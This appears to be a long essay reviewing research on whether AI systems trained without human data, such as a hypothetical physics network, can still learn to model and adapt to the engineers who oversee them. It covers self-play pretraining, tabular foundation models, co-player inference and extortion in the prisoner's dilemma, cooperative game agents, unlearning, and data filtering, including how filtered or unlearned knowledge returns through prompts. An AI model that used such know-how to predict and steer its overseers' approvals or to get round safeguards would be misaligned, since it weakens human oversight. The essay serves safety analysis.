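More self-play would not bring the loss below E, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation leaves 10^(−0.123), or about 75%, of the loss above E. For melodies α was 0.249, which leaves about 56%, and for one version of the speech recordings it was 0.260. Published exponents for networks that train directly on text run from 0.048 to 0.099, so the self-play learner improved at a comparable rate. These exponents don't measure how well it predicted text at any given moment.

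Cowsik and colleagues give some absolute scores, in bits per byte, for the averaged predictions of four learners with one million parameters each. Lower scores are better.

| Data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Classical melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Recorded speech (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
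| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Some of these numbers are less impressive than they look. A speech recording at the original rate has 16,000 values a second, so the learner's full context of 4,096 bytes covers only about a quarter of a second. The learner is predicting the shape of a sound wave and cannot predict what the speaker will say. In the melodies, each byte stands for a sixteenth note and a held note appears as a repeated "continue" byte, so a learner that can copy will do well.

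A loss of 5.34 bits on text means the learner's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing evenly among 40 characters. A predictor using only the frequencies of English letters, spaces and punctuation marks would need roughly four to five bits. More computation reduced the loss, but at the measured rate, halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 280 times as much. So the learner picked up something about English from the passage it was given, but nothing that required modeling who wrote the passage or why.

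### Six tasks in the prompt

Cowsik and colleagues also tested in-context learning directly. Each prompt listed some solved cases, with a marker byte before each one, and ended with an unsolved case. The learner had to work out the task from the examples. There were six tasks:

- *Reverse string:* repeat a sequence of bytes backwards.
- *Stack:* follow instructions to add items to a pile or take the top one off, and give the item that comes off last.
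- *Associative recall:* look up the partner of a byte in a list of pairs shown earlier.
- *Sum:* add two bytes, starting again from zero after 255.
- *Max* and *min:* two separate tasks, to find the largest or smallest of several bytes.

With enough examples, the learner got almost 100% on reversal, the stack and recall. It also improved on the other three tasks as examples accumulated. On the sum task, it changed its approach several times within one prompt, even though its weights stayed the same. It began by guessing common bytes, then copied earlier ones, then spread its probability over many bytes after several confident mistakes. After about four examples it could add the lower four bits of the two numbers, and by eight it could add the upper four as well.

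Two other kinds of training gave much poorer results. Learners trained on random programs, with no generator to choose them, showed hardly any in-context learning. Learners trained on random grammars, which are rule systems that produce nested sequences a little like sentences, were good at recall but weak on the other five tasks. They still predicted text and code better than the self-play learners did, but they did much worse on images, music and speech.

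All three training sets were artificial and contained no human language, but the resulting networks differed greatly in what they could learn from a prompt. An inspector who knows that the training data contained nothing about people still doesn't know how well the network can learn. The grammar result also gives some reason to doubt that the physics network would learn much about its engineers. Physics data are a narrower source than all possible programs, and training on them might produce a network that is very good at a few kinds of pattern and poor at the rest. That would depend on how varied the physics was.

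### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, such as the fact that English puts "u" after "q". Self-play can generate universal structure, but contingent information has to come from the world it describes.

They start from a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which relates a network's loss to its size and the amount of data it trained on. They then split the data term in two:

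L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here E is the loss that no amount of size or data would remove, and N is the number of parameters. D_c measures how much contingent information the model has to draw on, and D_u does the same for universal structure. The remaining letters are constants, and A, C, E and α need not have the same values as in the earlier formula. Each fraction shrinks as the model gets more of the resource underneath it. Training on ordinary text increases D_c and D_u together, so one can't tell from the total loss which of them is doing the work. Self-play increases only D_u. If the supply of universal structure grows as a power of the training time T, the formula becomes

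L = E′ + A/N^α + C′/T^(γη)

where η is the rate of that growth, and E′ is a higher floor that includes the missing contingent information. This has the same shape as the curves they measured.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the power-law growth in universal structure is an assumption that nobody measured separately. The formula also can't hold literally here. Cowsik and colleagues say that contingent information stays at zero during training, which would make B/D_c^β infinite, but a predictor that guesses evenly has a loss of no more than 8 bits. The formula is best read as a way to track what each kind of information contributes to the loss.

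Cowsik and colleagues note an important exception to these accounts in a footnote. The higher floor is unavoidable with a finite context, but it might disappear with an unlimited one, because the model could in theory learn any domain from it. Contingent information therefore doesn't have to be in the weights, since the engineers' correspondence also supplies it.

Once a network has the general method, a few dozen observations can be enough for it to learn a simple preference. Suppose each design has ten yes-or-no features, the engineers accept a design only if it has two particular ones, and the network sees forty of their verdicts. There are 45 possible pairs of features. If the features vary independently and each is present half the time, a wrong pair that shares one feature with the right pair matches any single verdict three times in four, so its chance of matching all forty is 0.75⁴⁰,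 or about one in 100,000. There are 16 such pairs, and pairs that share no feature are even less likely to match, so the chance that any wrong pair matches all forty verdicts is about one in 6,000. Real engineers are less consistent than this, and a real rule might not have this form.

### How clean was the training?

The self-play experiment used only small models, all with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues say the most immediate open question is whether the results persist in larger models.

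The training was not entirely free of human influence either. Cowsik and colleagues chose training settings partly by measuring loss on web text and human DNA, because the artificial data gave them no obvious way to choose. They call this limited leakage and stress that neither network trained on natural data. The main search covered four settings. If each had eight possible values, the final choice among 4,096 combinations could carry at most 12 bits of information, less than two characters of text. The programming language also has ten shorthand instructions that copy patterns common in programs written by people. Bloem tuned settings on validation data that included Wikipedia.

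Twelve bits are too few to store a vocabulary, let alone a description of human behaviour, but they can still favour a network that learns well from human text over one that doesn't. The leak therefore matters little if the inspectors are claiming that the weights store no facts about people, and somewhat more if they are claiming that the network isn't especially suited to learning about them.

Self-play might also help as a first stage before ordinary training. Cowsik and colleagues found that a learner that began with self-play needed about 421 million natural tokens to converge on photographs, against 588 million from a random start, though most of the difference in loss had gone by the end. If universal structure were scarce in ordinary training, we would expect artificial data to help quite generally. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested this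 with nested brackets, cellular automata and other sources, but not with self-play. With equal compute, starting with artificial data never beat training on text alone, even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. When they added the artificial stage without reducing the text training, it helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of text but not at one billion.

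One plausible explanation is that ordinary text already teaches universal structure quite easily. Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the artificial data once text training began. Neither finding contradicts the self-play results, because that learner did not train on text before the tests. But the findings give a laboratory little reason to give up human data for the sake of a better language model, so its reason would have to be safety.

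### From synthetic tables to real patients

Forty designs with their verdicts make a small table, and some networks are built to make predictions from small tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that receives a whole table as its context. Some rows include the answer, and the network fills in the missing answers for the rest in a single pass, with no change to its weights.

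Hollmann and colleagues trained their network on around 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, their software draws a random graph of causes and effects and assigns a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, to each link. It then sends random numbers through the graph, adding noise along the way. Some points in the graph become the table's columns, and another becomes the answer to predict. The columns have no meaning, so the network can learn only how columns tend to depend on one another.

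Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets. The strongest standard method they compared it with was CatBoost, which builds new decision trees for each table. On a scale where 1 is the best score any method achieved on a dataset and 0 is the worst, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification and CatBoost averaged 0.752, both with default settings. After tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. CatBoost still won on some datasets. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave TabPFN the positions where 1,000 photons had landed after passing through two slits, and it predicted the pattern of light on the detector.

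The same kind of network also works on data about people. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists medical uses that include diagnosing strokes, recommending treatment for breast cancer, and identifying stages of sleep from the sound of breathing. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a TabPFN tool that predicts how patients with acute respiratory failure will respond to ventilation without a breathing tube. TabPFN may have no great advantage over older methods on such data, judging by the title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. Matching them is enough to matter for inspection, because TabPFN can get from its context the knowledge of patients that older methods get by training on patients.

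This holds for more than one group's software. *Mitra* (Zhang, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on artificial tables generalise remarkably well to diverse real ones, often from a moderate number of examples.

Prior Labs, a company where several of TabPFN's inventors work, now develops the network. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, which has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows. In the company's own tests, models in this family rank first on seven benchmarks. One uses tables with text columns, such as names, addresses and free-text notes. Another includes predictions for a hospital or country absent from the examples. On those predictions, conventional networks that researchers had tuned for each table still did best when the comparison included very large tables.

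Some versions of these networks are freer of human data than others. Prior Labs states that it trained TabPFN-2.6 only on artificial tables. For the newest version, the designers adjusted the artificial tables to resemble kinds of real table on which earlier models had struggled, so some knowledge of real data influenced the training even where it included no real tables. *TabICLv2*, which describes a rival model, mentions a version of TabPFN-2.5 with extra training on real data.

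TabPFN also shows the limits of Bloem's guarantee about bias. Suppose a company gives such a network a table of past job applications, in which managers mostly rejected people from one part of town. The network will probably predict that the next applicant from there will be rejected. Inspectors could not find this prejudice in the weights, because it comes from the table.

### Why this is evidence about habits

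A network that predicts rejections in that table has the shallowest kind of human model. It has learned a regularity in what the managers do, and it doesn't need to represent what they believe about the applicants or what they want. The medical tables are even weaker evidence, because a patient's recovery depends largely on the body and only partly on people's decisions. Hollmann and colleagues' headline scores pool many different datasets, so they don't show how well TabPFN predicts human choices.

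A network could predict people's choices very well without modelling the beliefs behind them. Suppose an engineer skips the section on loads when she thinks a bracket has passed its test, and the network learns from a table that records only whether each bracket passed and whether she read that section. As long as her beliefs are correct, the test result is enough to predict her behaviour. But if a bracket fails and she believes a colleague who mistakenly tells her it passed, she will skip the section. The network receives the same input as for any other failure, so it will wrongly predict that she reads it.

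Somebody could add a column for what her colleagues told her. With enough cases in which the message and the test result differ, TabPFN might learn to base its predictions on the message. But most of the insight would have come from whoever added the column, who had already realised that she acts on what she has heard and not on the test itself. Designers of tables about people routinely contribute this kind of insight when they decide what to record.

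Letters and conversations aren't arranged in columns. The colleague's message would be among thousands of others in the engineers' correspondence, and the system would have to discover for itself that this message explains why she skipped the section. The self-play learner could find the rule for adding two bytes after eight examples, but those examples contained almost nothing except the numbers and their sum.

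## Can a learner trained without people adapt to the people it meets?

The engineers' correspondence also differs from a table in that the engineers react to what the system sends them. A system that acts and then watches the reaction can learn things about a partner that it couldn't learn by watching alone.

Suppose a player repeatedly meets the same partner in a game with two moves, cooperate and defect. The partner is equally likely to be one of three types: it always cooperates, it moves at random, or it copies the player's previous move. The player defects three times, and each time the partner defects on its next move. The first of these replies rules out the constant cooperator. A copier was certain to defect and a random partner had a 50% chance of it, so the probability that the partner is a copier rises from 1/3 to

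1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

The second reply raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 4/5, and the third to 1 / (1 + 0.125) = 8/9.

If the player had cooperated three times and the partner had cooperated each time in return, the constant cooperator and the copier would still be equally likely, at 8/17 each, because both respond to cooperation by cooperating. The player would have to defect at least once to tell them apart.

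The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Two cooperators therefore get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating with a constant cooperator or a random partner brings nothing in return, but a copier will cooperate in the next round, which gives the player 2 points. So a player who has worked out the partner's type should cooperate with the copier, except in the last round, and defect against the other two.

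### Working out who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks to play 100 rounds of this game at a time. Each network carried 128 numbers forward from round to round. Its weights stayed fixed during a game, so anything it learned about its partner had to be in those numbers.

A network played half of its games against another network that was also learning. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed strategy defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew these probabilities at random for each partner. The network received no label identifying its partner, so it had to work out who it was playing from the moves.

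They used two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, starts with a network that only predicts what will happen next in a game. It first learns from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose a move, the system then uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates how many points Q each move will bring. It adjusts the network's own probability p for the move like this:

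new probability ∝ p × e^(βQ)

With β set at 0.01, the adjustment is small. If cooperating is predicted to earn 10 points more than defecting, a 50% chance of cooperating rises to about 52.5%. But the network then trains on the resulting games, so the small changes add up. By the middle of a game, both the network's predictions and the simulated rounds reflect how this partner has been playing.

Weis and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 10 random seeds. With both methods, the learning networks ended up cooperating with each other. To see how this cooperation arose, the researchers also trained networks only against fixed strategies, then tested them against particular ones. Within a single game, these networks identified the strategy and switched to the best response to it.

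Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In one, Weis and colleagues told the network at the start of each game which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so the networks only played other learners. Weis and colleagues explain that neither setting gave the networks a reason to learn how to infer a partner's strategy, since they were either told it in advance or met partners that varied too little.

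None of these networks saw human data, yet only some learned to work out who they were playing. An inspector checking whether a network has machinery for modelling other agents would therefore learn something from how varied its training partners were and whether the training data labelled them.

Sometimes a player has to look for evidence about its partner. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, rewarded a network for doing this. During training, a classifier predicted which partner the network was facing from their interaction so far, and the network earned a bonus equal to the probability the classifier gave to the correct partner. In one of the test games, a cooking game, the partner works in a separate room. Going there to watch earns no immediate points, so without the bonus a network soon learns not to go. The bonus shrank to zero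 during training, but the network kept investigating. Ma and colleagues report that it adapted to unfamiliar partners and opponents faster than earlier methods did.

### How adapting makes a player exploitable

A partner that knows how a player adapts can take advantage of it. Suppose the partner always defects after the player defects, but cooperates after only eight in ten of the player's cooperative moves. The player gives up 1 point with each cooperative move and gets back 1.6 on average, so an adaptive player will learn to cooperate every time and will make 0.6 points a round. The partner receives 2 points every round and gives up 0.8 on average, so it makes 1.2. Game theorists call this extortion. Cooperating is worthwhile for the player as long as the partner returns more than half of the cooperative moves, so the partner could return barely more than half and keep almost 1.5 points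 a round.

Weis and colleagues took a network that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies, froze its weights, and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unequal terms. It scored about 1.25 points a round with standard reinforcement learning, more than the 1 point that fair cooperation yields, and about 0.9 with the predictive method. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether the frozen network in the second case was harder to exploit or the new network was less skilled at exploiting it.

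When Weis and colleagues made two exploiters play each other, each pressured the other to cooperate. Both became more cooperative within a game, and further training strengthened this tendency. The researchers explain the cooperation in their main experiment the same way, although every network there was trained only to increase its own score. The effect was less stable with standard reinforcement learning, and some of those pairs later returned to mutual defection.

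The exploiting network learned to exploit through weight updates over many games against one frozen opponent, so the experiment doesn't show that the engineers' system could invent extortion while it works. The frozen network is more like that system because it adapted to its partner with fixed weights, and it was the one exploited. If the engineers' system learns what gets a design accepted, an engineer who understands this could train it to do more than her share of favours for her.

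### Cooking with strangers

Research on cooperation with real people began with a discouraging result. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve as many bowls as they can. (Shah is the same Rohin Shah who later debated human models with Garrabrant.)

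Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, which means playing with copies of themselves, some in a small population of agents, and some with a model of human play. They had recorded between 12 and 17 games between people in each kitchen, and they used some of these to build the model and the rest to build a separate model for testing. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the other two kinds. But this analysis excluded 41 games, many of them because the participants were obstructing the agent or just watching it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

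The self-play agents had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. They were also bad at predicting what people would do next, and were often confident when wrong. Self-play had produced very strong players of competitive games, where an opponent's mistake helps the machine, but in a shared kitchen both cooks do worse when one makes an unexpected move.

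Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got a much better result by varying the partners. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. Then they trained a new agent to cook well with all 96. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adjusting. The clumsy earlier versions were essential. Paired with a program that imitated human play, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 dishes a game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with the finished versions.

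They then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent that had trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each comparison). People also preferred the new agent, although its lead over the human-model agent was slight (p = 0.047). Participants earned ten cents a dish and an average bonus of $6.74, so they delivered about 3.4 dishes a game across all the agents. The human model was built from half of a small dataset, with only five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

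Other researchers improved on this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained on several of the conventions that *Overcooked* players develop, such as which way to walk round a counter. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher with this agent (p = 0.045).

All of these agents were given the task, and their training assumed that their partners wanted to do it efficiently. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method had met only partners who made onion soup, and it spoiled the soup when a person wanted to make tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues had noted that their method doesn't infer human preferences in general and might produce poor partners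 where people's aims differ from what the score rewards.

### Many kitchens and one partner

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training an agent across many kitchens, which nobody had tried in their game. Each of their own agents had been trained in a single kitchen. They thought an agent that had to work in any kitchen might need more general ways of coordinating, and that self-play might then be good enough.

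Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens, and trained an agent in a stream of these for 3 billion steps with only itself as a partner. They kept the five standard kitchens out of its training to use as a test.

Eighty people took part, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher with them than an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method (p < 0.001), even though that agent had trained in those kitchens. The new agent scored lower than an agent trained with E3T, the best earlier method for a single kitchen. But when Jha and colleagues paired the single-kitchen agents with unfamiliar AI partners in 100 new kitchens, those trained by either method scored zero.

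People liked the new agent more than you'd expect from its score. They rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating to work with, and it bumped into them less often than any other agent did. After some extra training in the test kitchen, it received significantly higher overall ratings than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues think that adapting to people may have lowered its score, because an agent that goes along with a person's inefficient plan will deliver less soup.

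It is harder to tell whether any of these agents had a model of the people it played with. Jha and colleagues suspect that theirs had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, which can make an agent pleasant to work with even if it knows nothing about its partner. Strouse and colleagues' agent divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people do, but this could also be a fixed habit that happens to suit human partners. Better evidence would be an agent whose predictions of one person's moves improve during the game, or one that comes to treat two people differently after watching them both. The cooking studies show that an agent can work well with people it has never met, which doesn't always require a model of them.

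### Conventions that reasoning can't supply

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and give their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, winning all 13 of its games as Austria and averaging 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance.

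In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested the learner trained without people against bots that other researchers had built on records of human play, including SearchBot, which was among the strongest. They also made an agent that started from human games and then improved through self-play. If all seven players are equally good, each should score about 14.3%.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
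|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent started on human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started on human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone DORA playing against SearchBots does a little worse than average, while a lone SearchBot playing against DORAs does terribly. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within a set of conventions very different from people's. For example, when two players ally against a third, either can attack while the other supports. Either arrangement works if everyone expects it, but a player who expects the wrong one will fail. This problem doesn't arise in two-player games because they have no allies.

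The last two rows show that the difficulty wasn't specific to human play, since DORA also did poorly among copies of itself from a second training run. It could still beat weaker opponents, scoring 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a bot that Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). None of the opponents in the seven-player tests were people, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how DORA would do with people.

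*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA plays the full game poorly with agents other than itself. It describes a remedy that uses human data by penalising a player for straying too far from a model of human play. Such a player can predict people's moves at least as well as a model that only imitates people, and it plays far better.

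Self-play can't reveal which ally attacks and which supports, because the roles could be the other way round, but a player could learn this during a game by watching its neighbours. DORA had little reason to learn how to do so because it trained only against itself, and the same was true of Weis and colleagues' networks when they met no fixed strategies. DORA's failure is therefore weak evidence about a system that has learned to infer its partner's habits from context.

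### From training among agents to training on physics

Every system described here that trained without human data still had partners or opponents in training. Even Jha and colleagues' agent, which played only with itself, always shared the kitchen with something that moved and pursued a goal. It therefore had ample opportunity to develop agent-modelling machinery before it met a person. The physics network has never had a partner or an opponent. These experiments support the claim that a system can learn to work with people without training on people, but they provide much less evidence about a system trained only on physics.

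Some of the skill could still carry over, because recognizing a copier doesn't require the idea of an agent. To a network trained on physics, a partner who always cooperates is a constant signal, a random partner is noise, and a copier is an echo delayed by one step. Instruments produce all three, and a network that has learned to tell them apart could do the same arithmetic on the decisions of an engineer who rejects a design whenever the previous one used a thinner bracket.

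How the physics data are organised could also matter. If each series of measurements begins with the name of the material, the network can recall how that material behaves, much as Weis and colleagues' networks could when they were given their partner's strategy in advance. If the series come from many unlabelled materials, the network has to infer each material's behaviour from the first few readings. That is closer to the training that made those networks adapt, although a skill learned on materials may not work as well on people.

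Unlike an alloy, an engineer has aims and may change her behaviour in response to the system's. Physics data contain little that resembles this, but they might contain some. To predict when a thermostat will switch on a heater, a network needs to infer the thermostat's set temperature, which is a very simple version of inferring a goal. A laboratory could train a network on years of readings from temperature-controlled experiments without anybody thinking of them as data about agents. Inferring a set temperature is still much simpler than inferring that an engineer rejected a design because she wrongly believes the bracket failed its test.

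Predicting a partner is also different from acting on the prediction. A network trained only to predict measurements is not trained to choose its outputs for their effect on anybody. In Weis and colleagues' predictive method, a separate step turned predictions into choices by simulating the results of each move and favouring the moves that earned more points. The engineers might add a similar step to their own system to improve the designs it proposes. If they count an accepted design as a success, the system will search for designs it predicts they will accept, and the search itself needs no knowledge of people.

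## What happens when knowledge missing from the weights arrives through prompts, tools or memory?

An engineer could also give the system information by sending it a note about how her team reviews designs, connecting it to a search tool, or letting it keep a file of earlier exchanges. Researchers have tried something similar with language models. They remove a topic from the training data, or train a finished model to forget it, and then put the missing information in the prompt. These experiments test one step in the inspectors' reasoning, the inference that a system can't use information its weights don't contain. They don't test human-free training as a whole, because all these models learned from human text.

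### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) challenged that step in *UnUnlearning* with an example about animals. Suppose a model knows the features ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. To stop the model from reasoning about tigers, a developer removes that concept perfectly but leaves the features, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then restore everything the developer removed by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat.

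Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. In its strictest form, exact unlearning, the result is the same as if the model had never trained on the data. Shumailov and colleagues point out that no method could do better than this, yet a model that has never come across a tiger can still follow the definition. They write the result as

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model without the concept, and x is a question about the removed topic. Given a suitable prompt, the two models' answers should roughly agree.

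The developer could try removing features instead, but all five features that define a tiger also help define a cat or a zebra, so any deletion that blocks the tiger damages something the developer wanted to keep. The six features in the example can also form 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, only three of which have names. A model that can follow definitions can use any of the other 60 once someone describes it.

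Shumailov and colleagues argue this without reporting an experiment. They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to have limits too. Their argument depends on the model still having the necessary parts and being good enough at in-context learning to put them together.

The physics network may already have some of the parts needed to model a person. A thermostat with a stuck sensor will heat a room that is already warm, because it responds to the sensor's reading and not to the actual temperature. The engineer with a false belief about the bracket similarly acts on what she has heard. Somebody could use the formal notation the engineers share with the system to define a reviewer as a device whose output depends on a stored reading that messages can change. The stored reading is a crude version of a belief. This definition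 leaves out what the reviewer wants and why she trusts her colleagues, but it might be enough to predict that she will skip the section on loads.

In Shumailov and colleagues' example, however, the user deliberately supplies the definition. The engineers have no reason to write a definition of themselves, so the system would have to infer one from their correspondence, which is much harder than following one it was given.

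### A thousand questions, with and without the source

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the missing information arrives. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed a part of biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text.

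The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on the removed topic, where they scored at chance on some tests. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% right on the standard set of four-option questions, so O'Brien and colleagues set aside the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Inspectors who test a network for knowledge of people would have to watch for similar shortcuts.

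The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on scientific papers about the removed topic. After 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. By contrast, a model that had learned the topic and received a safeguard after training soon recovered the knowledge, even when retrained on ordinary encyclopedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works that treat resistance to this kind of tampering as strong evidence that a network lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour, and by that standard the filtered models did lack the removed knowledge.

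For the next test, the researchers took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions about them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that anyone else would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions with and without the abstract. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the organisation that led the training, reports that the filtered model did little better than guessing when it lacked the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. The small remaining difference may exist because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

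An abstract of perhaps a few hundred words nearly closed a gap that remained after 300 million tokens of retraining. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tests used different questions and the abstract contained the answer, whereas the retrained models had to answer from memory. Still, inspectors who relied on resistance to retraining would have underestimated what the models could do with a source in front of them, even though they were right about what the weights contained.

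O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that uses further training to scramble a model's activations when it processes the unwanted topic. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt, though not in every test. A laboratory committed to human-free training would have trouble using circuit breaking, because it requires training on examples of the topic to be suppressed, in this case material about people.

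The researchers mention two considerations that make the result less worrying for biology. A person with a search tool could look up the information without the model's help, and a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database that the model can use only when serving trusted users. Neither is very reassuring about models of people. The engineers already know their own habits, and the concern is that the system will learn them too. That information is also hard to keep in a separate database, because the system needs the engineers' verdicts on its designs to do its job.

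### Filtering word by word

A filter that drops whole documents will remove some useful text and miss unwanted passages in documents about other topics. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens to make models that knew biology but not medicine. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in the training text, then either replaced those tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but never trained the model to predict them.

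The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest one trained with placeholders predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. If the best size for a model grows with the square root of computing power, that unfiltered model would be about 84 times smaller, with roughly 20 million parameters. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

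Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. Sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in the context, which a search tool could supply. Rathi and Radford did not test this. They think filtering would still help in that case, because a model that has to reason at length about an unfamiliar topic gives a monitoring system more to examine.

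Rathi and Radford fitted probes to the models' activations to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. But when the probes had to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, they did worse on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate what they had trained on from what they hadn't. If so, a probe on the physics network might easily distinguish the engineers' messages from instrument readings just because the messages are unfamiliar. That would not mean that the network had a model of the engineers.

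Small traces of a topic can also matter more than their share of the training data suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an earlier language model that Radford helped build, trained on English documents with occasional snippets of French. With suitable prompts, it could produce some basic French. A few comments that technicians left in instrument logs might likewise teach the physics network a little human language, and the engineers' messages could add to that.

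Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for tokens about medicine, but their goal is to remove anything that improves a model's medical ability. A passage may teach a useful skill without mentioning the topic. For example, a classifier that searches for people would not flag thermostat readings in physics data, though they could teach a network a little about inferring goals.

### Forgetting a fact without losing the use of it

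Some companies want a model to be able to use information in a prompt even after that information has been erased from its weights. For example, a customer might ask a company to erase her personal details but still expect the model to understand them when she types them in. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six unlearning methods allow this.

The researchers used language models that had learned biographies of invented authors, whom the models could not have read about anywhere else. They applied each of six unlearning methods to 5% of this material and asked about the forgotten facts, with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using a fact supplied in the prompt. On the smaller of two models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT, performance with the fact supplied fell by between 15.5% and 100%. After one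 kind of unlearning, the model answered that an author had grown up in Tokyo, although the prompt stated that she had grown up in Karachi. After other methods, the model printed meaningless fragments.

Peng and colleagues blame the way these methods work. Most of them penalise the model for producing the forgotten content, and the penalty spreads to cases where the content is in the prompt. Their remedy adds a third term to the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

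loss = −λ₁F + λ₂R + λ₃C

F is the model's error on the facts it should forget, and the minus sign means training increases this error. R is its error on everything it should retain. C measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when both have the forgotten fact in the prompt. The three λs set how much each term counts.

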